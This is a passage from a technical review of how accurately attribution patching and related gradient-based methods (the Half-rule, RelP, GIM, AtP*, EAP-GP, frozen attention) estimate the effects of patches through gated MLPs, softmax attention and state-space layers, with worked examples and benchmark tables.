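The Half-rule halves the gradient that flows back to each factor, so the estimate becomes ½uΔg + ½gΔu. In code, this means replacing the product gu with 0.5 × gu + 0.5 × [gu], where the brackets mark a stop-gradient. This leaves the product's value unchanged.

If the patch sets both factors to zero, the Half-rule gives the exact change, −gu. The gradient of gu changes linearly along the path and reaches zero at the end, so its average is half its starting value. The Half-rule is the midpoint method for a path that ends at zero, and for other paths it can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient.

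| Change in (g, u) | Exact | Gradient | Half-rule | Midpoint or second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) to (3, 5) | 13 | 7 | 3.5 | 13 |
| (3, 5) to (1, 2) | −13 | −19 | −9.5 | −13 |
| (3, 5) to (0, 0) | −15 | −30 | −15 | −15 |
| (3, 5) to (3, 2) | −9 | −9 | −4.5 | −9 |

When only u changes, the gradient is exact and the Half-rule gives half the true effect. The Half-rule also gives about half the true effect for any small patch. If both factors change by the same fraction, the Half-rule is more accurate than the gradient only when the patch removes more than half of each.

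The usual argument for the Half-rule is that it conserves the total score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, consider a gated MLP with σ(z) frozen. Each neuron is then a constant times the product of two linear functions of the input. Doubling the input multiplies the output of such a function by four, and its input times its gradient equals twice its output. They point out that without the Half-rule, a score doubles each time its path passes through a gated MLP, so a path through three such MLPs would have eight times the score it should.

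Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) use the same halving in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* and describe its main weakness. They call the rule too coarse for patches to components such as a single attention head. Dividing by two makes sense if both factors depend fully on whatever the patch changes, as they do when it replaces the whole input. But a single head supplies only part of the residual stream, and that part may affect one projection much more than the other.

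Most patches replace one activation with another instead of setting it to zero. Halving may help with these patches because an unrelated replacement resembles a removal on average. If the new values of g and u average zero over many prompts and are uncorrelated, the average true change is −gu, the average gradient estimate is −2gu, and the average Half-rule estimate is −gu. Real models meet these conditions only roughly. SiLU never goes below about −0.28 but has no upper limit, so gates need not average zero. Paired prompts also usually differ in just a word or two, so the new values are often close to the old ones.

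### The activation function and the Identity-rule

The calculations above start from a given change in g. A patch to the input changes z first, and SiLU turns that into a change in g along a curve. Its slope is

SiLU′(z) = σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)),

which is 1.09 at z = 2, 0.5 at z = 0 and −0.05 at z = −4. A gradient estimate for a gated neuron therefore has an error from the curve as well as from the product. In an ordinary MLP, the curve is the only source of error.

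The Identity-rule freezes σ(z) in SiLU, or Φ(z) in GELU, which turns the activation function into multiplication by a constant. For SiLU, the estimated change is σ(z)Δz, which is exact for a patch that sets z to zero. Halving the gradient would not be exact for that patch, even though SiLU is the product of z and σ(z), because σ(z) goes to ½ rather than to zero.

| Change in z | Exact change in SiLU | Gradient | Second-order | Identity-rule |
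|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.2 | 0.219 | 0.218 | 0.219 | 0.176 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −2.081 | −1.762 |
| 2 to −4 | −1.834 | −6.545 | −5.644 | −5.285 |
| −4 to 2 | 1.834 | −0.316 | −0.906 | 0.108 |

The gradient estimate is almost exact for the small change in z from 2 to 2.2, where the Identity-rule is 20% too low. All three estimates are poor for a patch that closes an open gate, moving z from 2 to −4, because they extend the steep part of the curve into the flat region. They are also poor for a patch that opens a closed gate. At z = −4 the curve slopes slightly downwards, so the gradient estimate has the wrong sign, and the second-order term makes it worse. The Identity-rule gets the sign right but gives only 6% of the true change. These errors come from saturation, which neither rule corrects.

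A complete gated neuron with z = 2 and u = 3 has an activation of 5.28, so setting both z and u to zero changes it by −5.28. The gradient estimate is −11.83, more than twice the true change. A midpoint gradient and a second-order estimate both give −4.98, which is within 6% of the true change. They are no longer exact because SiLU has higher derivatives that the product does not. The Identity-rule and Half-rule together give exactly −5.28.

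Zhang and Wang tested whether the curvature of the activation function predicts the error of attribution patching for MLP neurons. They compared f″(z), the second derivative of the activation function f, with the second derivative of the metric through the whole network. In three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the second-order term ½f″(z)δ² gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from the layers after the neuron.

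This conclusion is plausible, but the test is a little unfair to the local correction. For an ordinary neuron with output h = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = f″(z) × ∂M/∂h + f′(z)² × ∂²M/∂h².

The first term comes from the neuron's own curve. It includes ∂M/∂h, the effect of the neuron's output on the metric, which varies between neurons and can be positive or negative. The correction Zhang and Wang describe omits this factor, so it would work badly even if the rest of the network were linear.

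### Patches after the multiplication

A patch to an MLP's output overwrites the product of the gate multiplication with a stored value, so it does not pass through that MLP's own gate. The same is true of a patch to a neuron's activation gu, since only a matrix multiplication lies between gu and the MLP's output. In both cases, the patch's effect enters the residual stream and reaches the gates of later MLPs, where it can change both factors. A patch to the last MLP's output therefore passes through no gate.

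A patch to the residual stream before an MLP passes through that MLP's gate and every later one. If gates are a large source of error, the error should be easiest to find in such patches.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the patch δ by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching. In the backward pass, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues apply the LN-rule to normalization layers, the Identity-rule to activation functions and the Half-rule to gates. Linear layers and attention keep their ordinary gradients.

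Of the eight models used to test RelP, only the two Qwen2 models and Gemma2-2B have gated MLPs. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only in the LN-rule and the Identity-rule.

The test used 100 pairs of IOI prompts, generated from three templates. The prompts in each pair are identical except that the subject and the indirect object are swapped, and the metric is the logit difference between the two names. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and computed the Pearson correlation between each estimate and the result of exact patching. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

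| Model | Gated MLP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | No | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | No | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | No | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
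| Pythia-70M | No | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | No | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Yes | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | Yes | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP has a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The largest gain is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation is 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

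GPT-2 Large has no gates, so all of this gain comes from the LN-rule and the Identity-rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the rules separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Part of the gain probably comes from a few components. In GPT-2 Small, RelP is much closer to exact patching at the first MLP, where Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable. A Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest values, so a bad estimate for one important layer can lower it a lot.

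The correlations for MLP outputs don't suggest that gates make attribution patching worse, since they average 0.35 in the five ungated models and 0.70 in the three gated ones. For the residual stream, the correlations average 0.72 in the ungated models and 0.44 in the gated ones. We would expect this drop if gates caused much of the error, because residual-stream patches pass through more gates.

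But the models differ in other ways. Qwen2 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, for instance, and Gemma 2 also normalizes each layer's output. Within the Qwen2 family, the correlation for the residual stream falls from 0.684 in the small model to 0.230 in the large one, although both have gates. Qwen2-7B also has low correlations for attention outputs, and RelP raises none of its correlations above 0.63. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between models is due to gates rather than size or other design choices.

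Correlation is also a poor test of the Half-rule, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The rule can improve the correlation only by changing the weight of paths through gates relative to paths that bypass them.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They built the circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. They selected the features on 300 examples and tested the circuits on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. Around 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Pythia has no gates, so this result doesn't test the Half-rule.

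### Tests on gated models

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated MLPs, and also froze the attention weights. When they built circuits from single neurons, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the agreement. Integrated gradients with ten steps needed more neurons to do as well.

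RelP did no better overall than plain attribution patching when Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. Both methods averaged 0.08 on a public five-task benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, where zero is the best score. RelP was slightly better on arithmetic and hard science questions, and slightly worse on easy science questions and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. Arora and colleagues reported the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a small advantage in this comparison.

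The rules may matter more for neurons than for whole layers. The two experiments cannot confirm this, because in the neuron experiment Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients rather than the plain gradient.

The choice of method changes the results in gated models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored the components of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models on six tasks, using both RelP and integrated gradients between the two prompts' token vectors. On the same example, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks shared 56%. Both methods are estimates, so comparing them doesn't show which is closer to exact patching.

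Edin and colleagues came closer to testing the Half-rule. Their method, GIM, combines halving with frozen normalization scales and a change to the softmax gradient. They scored the words of a prompt with it, then blanked the words in order of score to see how quickly the model's output changed. They repeated this with each part of the method left out, using six datasets and five models with gated MLPs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Leaving out halving worsened the results for every model on every dataset, by both of their measures. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, it reduced the average effect of blanking the highest-scoring words first from 0.59 to 0.09 of the original output.

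This is strong evidence that halving helps to rank input words, but GIM halves the gradient at three places: the MLP gate, the product of queries and keys in attention, and the product of attention weights and values. Edin and colleagues removed all three halvings at once, so it is unknown how much the gate's halving contributes. Also, replacing a word with a blank is close to removing it, and the Half-rule suits that kind of patch best.

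They also found that halving the gradient of the product and freezing the normalization scale help much more together than separately. The algebra suggests why. Suppose a patch sets the whole residual stream to zero just before an MLP. The ordinary gradient of the normalization predicts no change, so halving makes no difference. If the scale is frozen, the whole patch reaches the gate, but the gradient of the product then doubles the estimate. Freezing and halving together give the right answer, apart from the error due to the activation function. Testing the Half-rule without freezing the scale could therefore make it look useless.

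One study, *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024), did remove only the Half-rule, but in Mamba rather than an MLP. Mamba is a state-space model that multiplies the output of its recurrence by a gate. The study scored the words of film reviews, and its measure of how well the scores ranked the words was 1.978 with the Half-rule, 1.721 without it, and 1.577 with the gate frozen instead. This suggests that splitting the score between both factors is better than giving all of it to one.

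Another approach measures and corrects the errors without identifying their cause. Zhang and colleagues did this for neurons in the gated MLPs of Gemma-2-9B and two larger Qwen3 models. They found that on any one prompt, many neurons' errors have the same sign. They therefore patched 256 neurons per layer to measure their exact effects, including a sample that covered both small and large estimates, and added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron.

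In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The errors' shared sign suggests a systematic cause, but gates are only one possibility. Patching a neuron bypasses its own gate, and the error in its estimate could come from any later layer.

### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the activation function:

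MLP(x) = W_down [(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)].

Each output coordinate of a bilinear layer is a quadratic function of the input, xᵀBx, for some symmetric matrix B. A patch δ to the input changes that coordinate by 2δᵀBx + δᵀBδ. The gradient gives the first term and a second-order correction gives the second, so the second-order estimate is exact for a patch of any size. A bilinear neuron also cannot saturate, because the function has no flat region. Both properties hold for a single layer whose input is already normalized. In a deep network, later layers multiply these products together, and the normalization and softmax between layers add other nonlinearities.

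Arora and colleagues note that Pearce and colleagues (2025) discuss the benefits of bilinear MLPs for interpretability. Arora and colleagues' frozen version of Llama's MLP is also bilinear, but only for computing scores on a given prompt, because the values of σ(z) change with the input.

None of these studies isolates how much error an MLP's gate adds to attribution patching. Researchers could measure this by training models that differ only in having ordinary, gated or bilinear MLPs, and comparing attribution patching estimates with exact patching in each. An experiment needing less compute would be to rerun RelP on Qwen2 and Gemma 2 without the Half-rule but with RelP's other rules, and measure the size of the errors as well as the correlation with exact patching.

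## Softmax attention

An attention head also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. If a patch changes both, the gradient estimate leaves out the product of the two changes, as it does at an MLP's gate. The softmax that produces the weights adds a separate error because it is nearly flat once one position has almost all of the weight.

At each position, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, all linear functions of the normalized residual stream. To produce its output at one position, it compares that position's query with the key of every position j so far:

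sⱼ = q · kⱼ/√d, Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σₗ exp(sₗ), o = Σⱼ Aⱼvⱼ.

sⱼ is the attention score, Aⱼ is the attention weight and d is the number of coordinates in a key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A final matrix maps the output o into the residual stream. A patch to a value doesn't change the weights, so the head's output changes linearly and the estimate is exact up to that point. Patches to queries and keys go through the softmax.

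### The softmax derivative

Raising one score raises that position's weight and lowers all the others:

∂Aⱼ/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ), and ∂Aₗ/∂sⱼ = −AⱼAₗ for l ≠ j.

The first of these derivatives peaks at 0.25, when the weight is ½. At a weight of 0.99 or 0.01 it is only 0.0099.

To get from the weights to the metric, let gⱼ = ∂M/∂Aⱼ, the rate at which the metric responds to weight j alone. The chain rule gives

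∂M/∂sⱼ = Aⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), with ḡ = Σₗ Aₗgₗ.

A score therefore has a sizeable gradient only if its position has a sizeable weight and affects the metric differently from the average attended position. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the same derivative to separate the query and key paths into the softmax. The gradient at a query is a weighted sum of keys. The gradient at a key is a weighted sum of queries, because every later position can attend to that key.

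Patching a query changes all of that position's attention scores at once. *Echo* (2026) writes the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query as VᵀSK/√d, where the rows of K and V are the keys and values, A is the vector of attention weights, and S = diag(A) − AAᵀ is a covariance matrix. As one position takes all the weight, S shrinks to zero and so does the gradient at the query, even if a large patch would move the attention elsewhere.

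### Patching one key

When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(sⱼ) gives

Aⱼ = σ(mⱼ), with mⱼ = sⱼ − log Σₗ≠ⱼ exp(sₗ),

where σ is the logistic function and mⱼ is the score's margin over the other keys. With only two positions, the margin is the difference between the two scores.

The other positions share the remaining weight in unchanged proportions. If v̄ is the average of their values, weighted by those proportions, the output is Aⱼvⱼ + (1 − Aⱼ)v̄, and a key patch changes it by exactly ΔAⱼ(vⱼ − v̄). The gradient estimate has the same direction but replaces ΔAⱼ with Aⱼ(1 − Aⱼ)Δsⱼ. At a single query position, the estimate of the head's output is therefore wrong only in the size of the weight change.

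Suppose a patch lowers the score by 12. If the margin starts at 6, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. The slope at the start is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.030. If the margin starts at 0, the weight falls from 0.5 almost to 0. The slope there is 0.25, so the gradient predicts a drop of 3, which is impossible for a weight between 0 and 1.

| Change in margin | Exact change in weight | Gradient | Second-order | Ten gradients along the path |
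|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.4 | −0.099 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.099 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.206 | −0.994 |
| −6 to 6 | +0.995 | +0.030 | +0.206 | +0.994 |
| 0 to −12 | −0.500 | −3.000 | −3.000 | −0.650 |
| −12 to 0 | +0.500 | +0.00007 | +0.0005 | +0.350 |

The second-order term, which Zhang and Wang use to correct whole-model estimates, recovers about a fifth of the change in the second and third rows. It is zero for a margin that starts at 0, because the sigmoid has no curvature there. Averaging ten gradients works well when the steep part of the sigmoid lies in the middle of the path, and less well when it lies at one end.

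When a researcher uses the gradient to shortlist components for exact patching, the patching corrects the scores of overestimated components, but an underestimated component may never be shortlisted. Heads that put nearly all their attention on one position are the most likely to cause such omissions.

### Recomputing the softmax

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia-12B and found many misses of this kind. The components that attribution patching ranked much too low were often queries and keys, and patching many of these substantially changed an attention weight.

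Their repair is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. If A′ⱼ is the weight after the patch, the estimate is

Δ̂ = Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ)gⱼ.

For the margin that goes from 6 to −6, the estimate then uses the true drop of 0.995 instead of 0.030. In the Pythia-12B comparison, this change accounted for most of the improvement over plain attribution patching.

The repair takes less compute than two forward passes for queries and keys together. For queries, it combines the stored queries from the other prompt with the keys of the run under study, which takes about as much compute as the model's ordinary attention. For keys, recomputing all the weights separately for each patched key would take on the order of T³ operations in a text of T tokens. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T². This is possible because, as the sigmoid formula shows, the other positions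 keep their proportions, so one new weight for each pair of query and key determines all the rest.

The repair covers only patches made directly to queries and keys. It still uses the ordinary gradient to estimate how a patch to an earlier head or MLP changes attention weights, and how a query patch changes them in later layers. Saturation can make those estimates too small as well.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) applies the same idea to edges between positions. The method patches a single query, key or value, recomputes the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. With the values fixed, a head's output is linear in its attention weights, so for one query and one key this gives the same number as the formula above.

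On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier, position-specific circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using the exact softmax, because the older method also forces each edge to be in the circuit at every position or at none.

### Effects that cancel

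Kramár and colleagues' other repair, GradDrop, deals with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. An indirect effect that runs through the blocked layer can then no longer cancel the direct effect. GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

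In the earlier example, the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, and a 5% error shrinks the estimated total from 0.05 to 0.0025. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them, blocking that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten layers leaves 0.0025. The 12 estimates add up to 1.025, and dividing by 11 gives a score of 0.093. This is almost twice the true effect, but it is large enough for the component to be selected for an exact test.

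GradDrop discards the sign of the effect and needs as many backward passes as the model has layers. The evidence for the cancellation explanation is also mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined three MLP neurons or layers that GradDrop most clearly moved up the ranking. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

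No repair catches every large effect, so AtP* adds a statistical check. After testing the highest-ranked components, it patches random groups of the rest and uses the results to bound the chance that a large effect remains among them.

Cancellation can also happen after the estimates are made, when researchers add up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues measured this on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 Small by ranking the edges twice, once by the sum of their scores over positions and once by the sum of the absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by a single method from different subsets of the data.

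### Flat stretches on an integration path

Saturation can also affect integrated gradients. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tracked the gradient for one edge in the same task as they moved its activation in a straight line between two prompts. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that this distorts the average, and replace the straight line with a path that depends on the model.

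The path starts at the clean activation. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the corrupted output. The method averages the gradients at five points along the path and multiplies the average by the total change in the activation.

In GPT-2 Small, they compared circuits that kept 2.5% of the edges:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object task | Time | Faithfulness, later-year task | Time |
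|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP, five steps | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain was large on three of the six tasks and small on others. On a test of gendered pronouns after job titles, for instance, faithfulness was 92.7%, compared with 90.8% for integrated gradients. Taking more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. All the models in the study belong to the GPT-2 family.

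The results are better supported than the explanation. The metric barely changes along a flat stretch, so that stretch should add almost nothing and is not an error in itself. Five evenly spaced gradients on the path from a margin of 6 to −6 give −0.984, close to the true −0.995, although both ends of the path are flat. The average fails when all the points miss the steep part, as on a path from 60 to −60, where five gradients give −0.0003.

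EAP-GP's formula also differs from integrated gradients. Integrating along a curved path means multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line change, so its scores need not add up to the true change in the metric, even with many steps. The gradient that Zhang, Dong and colleagues measured also passes through every layer after the edge, so the flat stretches could come from the MLPs or the final probabilities as well as from the attention softmax.

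### Redistribution among keys

The saturated heads described so far put nearly all their weight on one position. A head can also split its attention between several positions that carry the same information. If one of these positions loses weight, the softmax shifts that weight to the others and the output stays almost the same. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

An attention head with three positions, scores of 6, 6 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0 gives the first two positions weights of about 0.499 each and outputs 0.999. Lowering the first score by 12 moves its weight to the second position, and the output falls by only 0.001. Lowering the first two scores by 12 each moves nearly all the weight to the third position, and the output falls by 0.994.

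The gradient is small for both attended scores because each position's contribution is almost equal to the average. It predicts a fall of 0.007 if one score drops by 12, and 0.015 if both do.

Edin and colleagues prove a bound for the general case. Choose a threshold ε and suppose that all positions with weights above ε have the same gⱼ. For any of these positions,

|∂M/∂sⱼ| ≤ ε Aⱼ Σₗ |gⱼ − gₗ|,

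where the sum runs over the positions with weights of ε or less. The smaller the threshold at which the condition holds, the closer the gradient is to zero.

Whether this makes attribution patching wrong depends on the patch. If a patch changes only the first key, exact patching also shows almost no effect, so the small gradient is accurate. If a patch changes the query, or an earlier component that feeds both keys, both scores can fall together, which produces a large effect that the gradient does not capture.

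The second case is also saturation, but by a group of keys instead of a single key. Two positions with equal values act as one position whose margin over the third is 6.7. Recomputing the softmax exactly gives the right weights in both cases, but only for patches to the queries or keys.

Edin and colleagues looked for heads in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output, to see how common redistribution is. They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. The counts depend on the chosen thresholds, and the search selected cases that met the condition of the proof. The counts therefore indicate that such cases are common but don't measure how much error they cause overall.

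### GIM

Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores at once. The model's forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass, GIM computes the softmax derivative as if all scores were divided by a temperature of 2:

Bⱼ = exp(sⱼ/2)/Σₗ exp(sₗ/2), and ∂M/∂sⱼ ≈ ½Bⱼ(gⱼ − Σₗ Bₗgₗ).

Halving the scores makes the weights more even, so the derivative is larger for a saturated head. For the single key with a margin of 6, when the score drops by 12, the ordinary gradient gives an estimated fall in weight of 0.030. Halving the scores raises this estimate to 0.27, but the true fall is 0.995. For a margin of 0 and the same drop in score, halving reduces the estimate from 3 to 1.5, but the true fall is 0.5. Both estimates improve but remain inaccurate. For a small patch at a margin of 0, where the ordinary gradient is almost exact, the new estimate is half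 the true effect.

In the example with three positions, GIM's softmax derivative predicts a fall of 0.07 when one score is patched and 0.14 when both are, but the exact values are 0.001 and 0.994. For the patch to one score, it is much less accurate than the ordinary gradient. We would expect this from a method designed to estimate the joint effect, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a given patch may not change all the interacting scores.

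GIM also freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient at each product. Attention contains two products, and a patch to one key changes only one factor in each, so the two halvings cut the patch's estimated effect to a quarter. For the margin of 6, the estimate falls from 0.27 to 0.07.

The main test used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its CPR score measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves as it grows from a few edges to the whole model, and higher is better. Across eleven model-task combinations, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients between the prompts' token vectors, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.27 for a random ranking.

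A method can score well on CPR without agreeing closely with exact patching. Edin and colleagues report scores for exact patching of single edges on three combinations of model and task. It scored slightly higher than GIM on indirect object identification in GPT-2, at 2.30 against 2.24. In Qwen-2.5 it scored far lower, at 1.21 against 2.02 on the same task and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple-choice questions. Since the exact effects of single edges can score lower than an estimate, CPR must depend on something other than the accuracy of those effects, such as whether a method accounts for edges that work together.

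Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, point out two other weaknesses of CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a very high value at one circuit size can hide low values at others, and CPR depends mostly on large circuits. GIM did about as well as integrated gradients on the benchmark's other measure, which uses the magnitudes of the scores but not their signs. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage on CPR may come from distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones.

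GIM no longer leads the benchmark. Arora, Acharya and colleagues use gradient descent to learn a ranking of components, so that the model keeps its behaviour when only the top-ranked ones are left intact. In September 2026 their method led the public leaderboard with a score of 5.6, and the next entry scored 1.95.

Edin and colleagues' word-ranking test, which left out one part of GIM at a time, also covered the softmax gradient. Averaged over all models and datasets, the output fell by these amounts when they blanked the highest-scoring words and when they kept only those words:

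| Version | Fall after blanking top words (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only top words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary normalization gradient | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The change to the softmax has the smallest effect by far. On the first measure, restoring the ordinary softmax gradient made the results worse in 17 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, and better in nine. The test concerns input words, and the temperature might matter more for circuits, but Edin and colleagues expected the results to carry over because both uses depend on the same gradients.

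A comparison with AttnLRP, a relevance propagation method for transformers, supports the same conclusion. Like GIM, AttnLRP halves the gradient at the attention products and freezes the normalization scale, but it leaves the softmax derivative unchanged. It still beat GIM on several combinations of model and dataset, although GIM did better on most. So there is good evidence that redistribution happens, but little evidence that correcting for it is what makes GIM work.

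### Freezing the attention weights

Freezing the attention weights avoids the softmax derivative altogether. Ali and colleagues call this the AH-rule. With constant weights, a head's output is a fixed sum of its values, so relevance propagation can pass the total score through it unchanged. The methods in use now differ in how they treat each step of the head, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues set out:

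| Method | Weights × values | Softmax | Queries × keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | Gradient to both | Ordinary | Gradient to both |
| AttnLRP | Half to each | Ordinary | Half to each |
| GIM | Half to each | Temperature of 2 | Half to each |
| AH-rule | Values only | No gradient | No gradient |

The AH-rule gives every query and key a score of zero. If a patch lowers one key's margin from 6 to −6, the head almost completely stops copying the value at that position and copies the others instead, but the estimate with frozen attention weights is zero. For this reason, Edin and colleagues object that the rule may discard crucial information.

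Ameisen and colleagues' circuit tracing has the same limit. Its graphs can show what information a head copies from one position to another, but not why the head attends to the position it copies from.

How much this matters depends on how much of a patch's effect passes through the attention weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured this in six language models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters. They replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and position with its value from another prompt, then repeated the patch with every later attention weight held at its unpatched value. Summed over 18,221 such sites in grammar, sentiment and factual tasks, the runs with frozen attention weights kept 0.90 of the effect.

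This suggests that most of the effect of these patches comes from changes in the information that heads copy, not in where they attend. But the measurement comes from real runs, in which the MLPs and normalizations responded to the patch as usual, so a gradient estimate with frozen attention can still be wrong about those layers. The sum also mostly reflects the sites with the largest effects, so some sites may depend on attention much more than the total suggests.

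Freezing the attention weights removed a smaller share, 0.39 of the summed effect, when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only part of the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the stream so that copying only the part along it from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. In many cases, patching this direction had a larger effect than patching the whole stream at the same site, and freezing removed 0.58 of that excess.

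Part of a change can affect attention more than the whole change does. Let c be the gradient of an attention score with respect to the residual stream near the unpatched state. Patching the whole stream by δ changes the score by c · δ, while patching only along a unit direction u changes it by (c · u)(u · δ). Suppose δ = (3, 0) and c = (0, 8). The whole patch leaves the score unchanged, because c · δ = 0. Patching only along u = (1, 1)/√2 changes the stream by (1.5, 1.5) and raises the score by 12. If the margin starts at −6, this raises the attention weight from 0.002 to 0.998.

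In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge whether a film review was positive. Patching the whole residual stream at the review's verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the difference between the two prompts, while patching only the trained direction moved it by 86%. On the half of the prompt pairs that switched the review from positive to negative, freezing the attention weights removed nearly all of the excess over the whole-stream patch. At the last word, where the model produces its answer, freezing them removed none of the excess.

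The 0.90 figure may therefore not hold for patches to single heads or neurons, which also change only part of the stream. We also cannot assume that such patches depend on attention as much as the trained directions do, because training selected those directions for their effect on the answer.

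## State-space recurrences

A state-space layer carries a fixed-size state from one position to the next, whereas an attention head's computation grows with the length of the text because it attends to every earlier position. At each step, the state-space layer decays its old state, writes in new information and reads out an output. If the rates of decay, writing and reading are constant, a gradient estimate through the layer is exact. In Mamba and its successors, these rates depend on the input, so the estimate can be several times too large or too small.

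### Fixed recurrences

The simplest version is

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, yₜ = Chₜ,

where xₜ is the input at position t, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. Ā sets how much of the state survives a step, B̄ how strongly the layer writes the input, and C how it reads the state. A real layer runs many of these channels in parallel, each with a state of several numbers. The formulas here follow one number in one channel.

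Starting from an empty state and substituting repeatedly gives

yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ C Āᵗ⁻ˢ B̄ xₛ.

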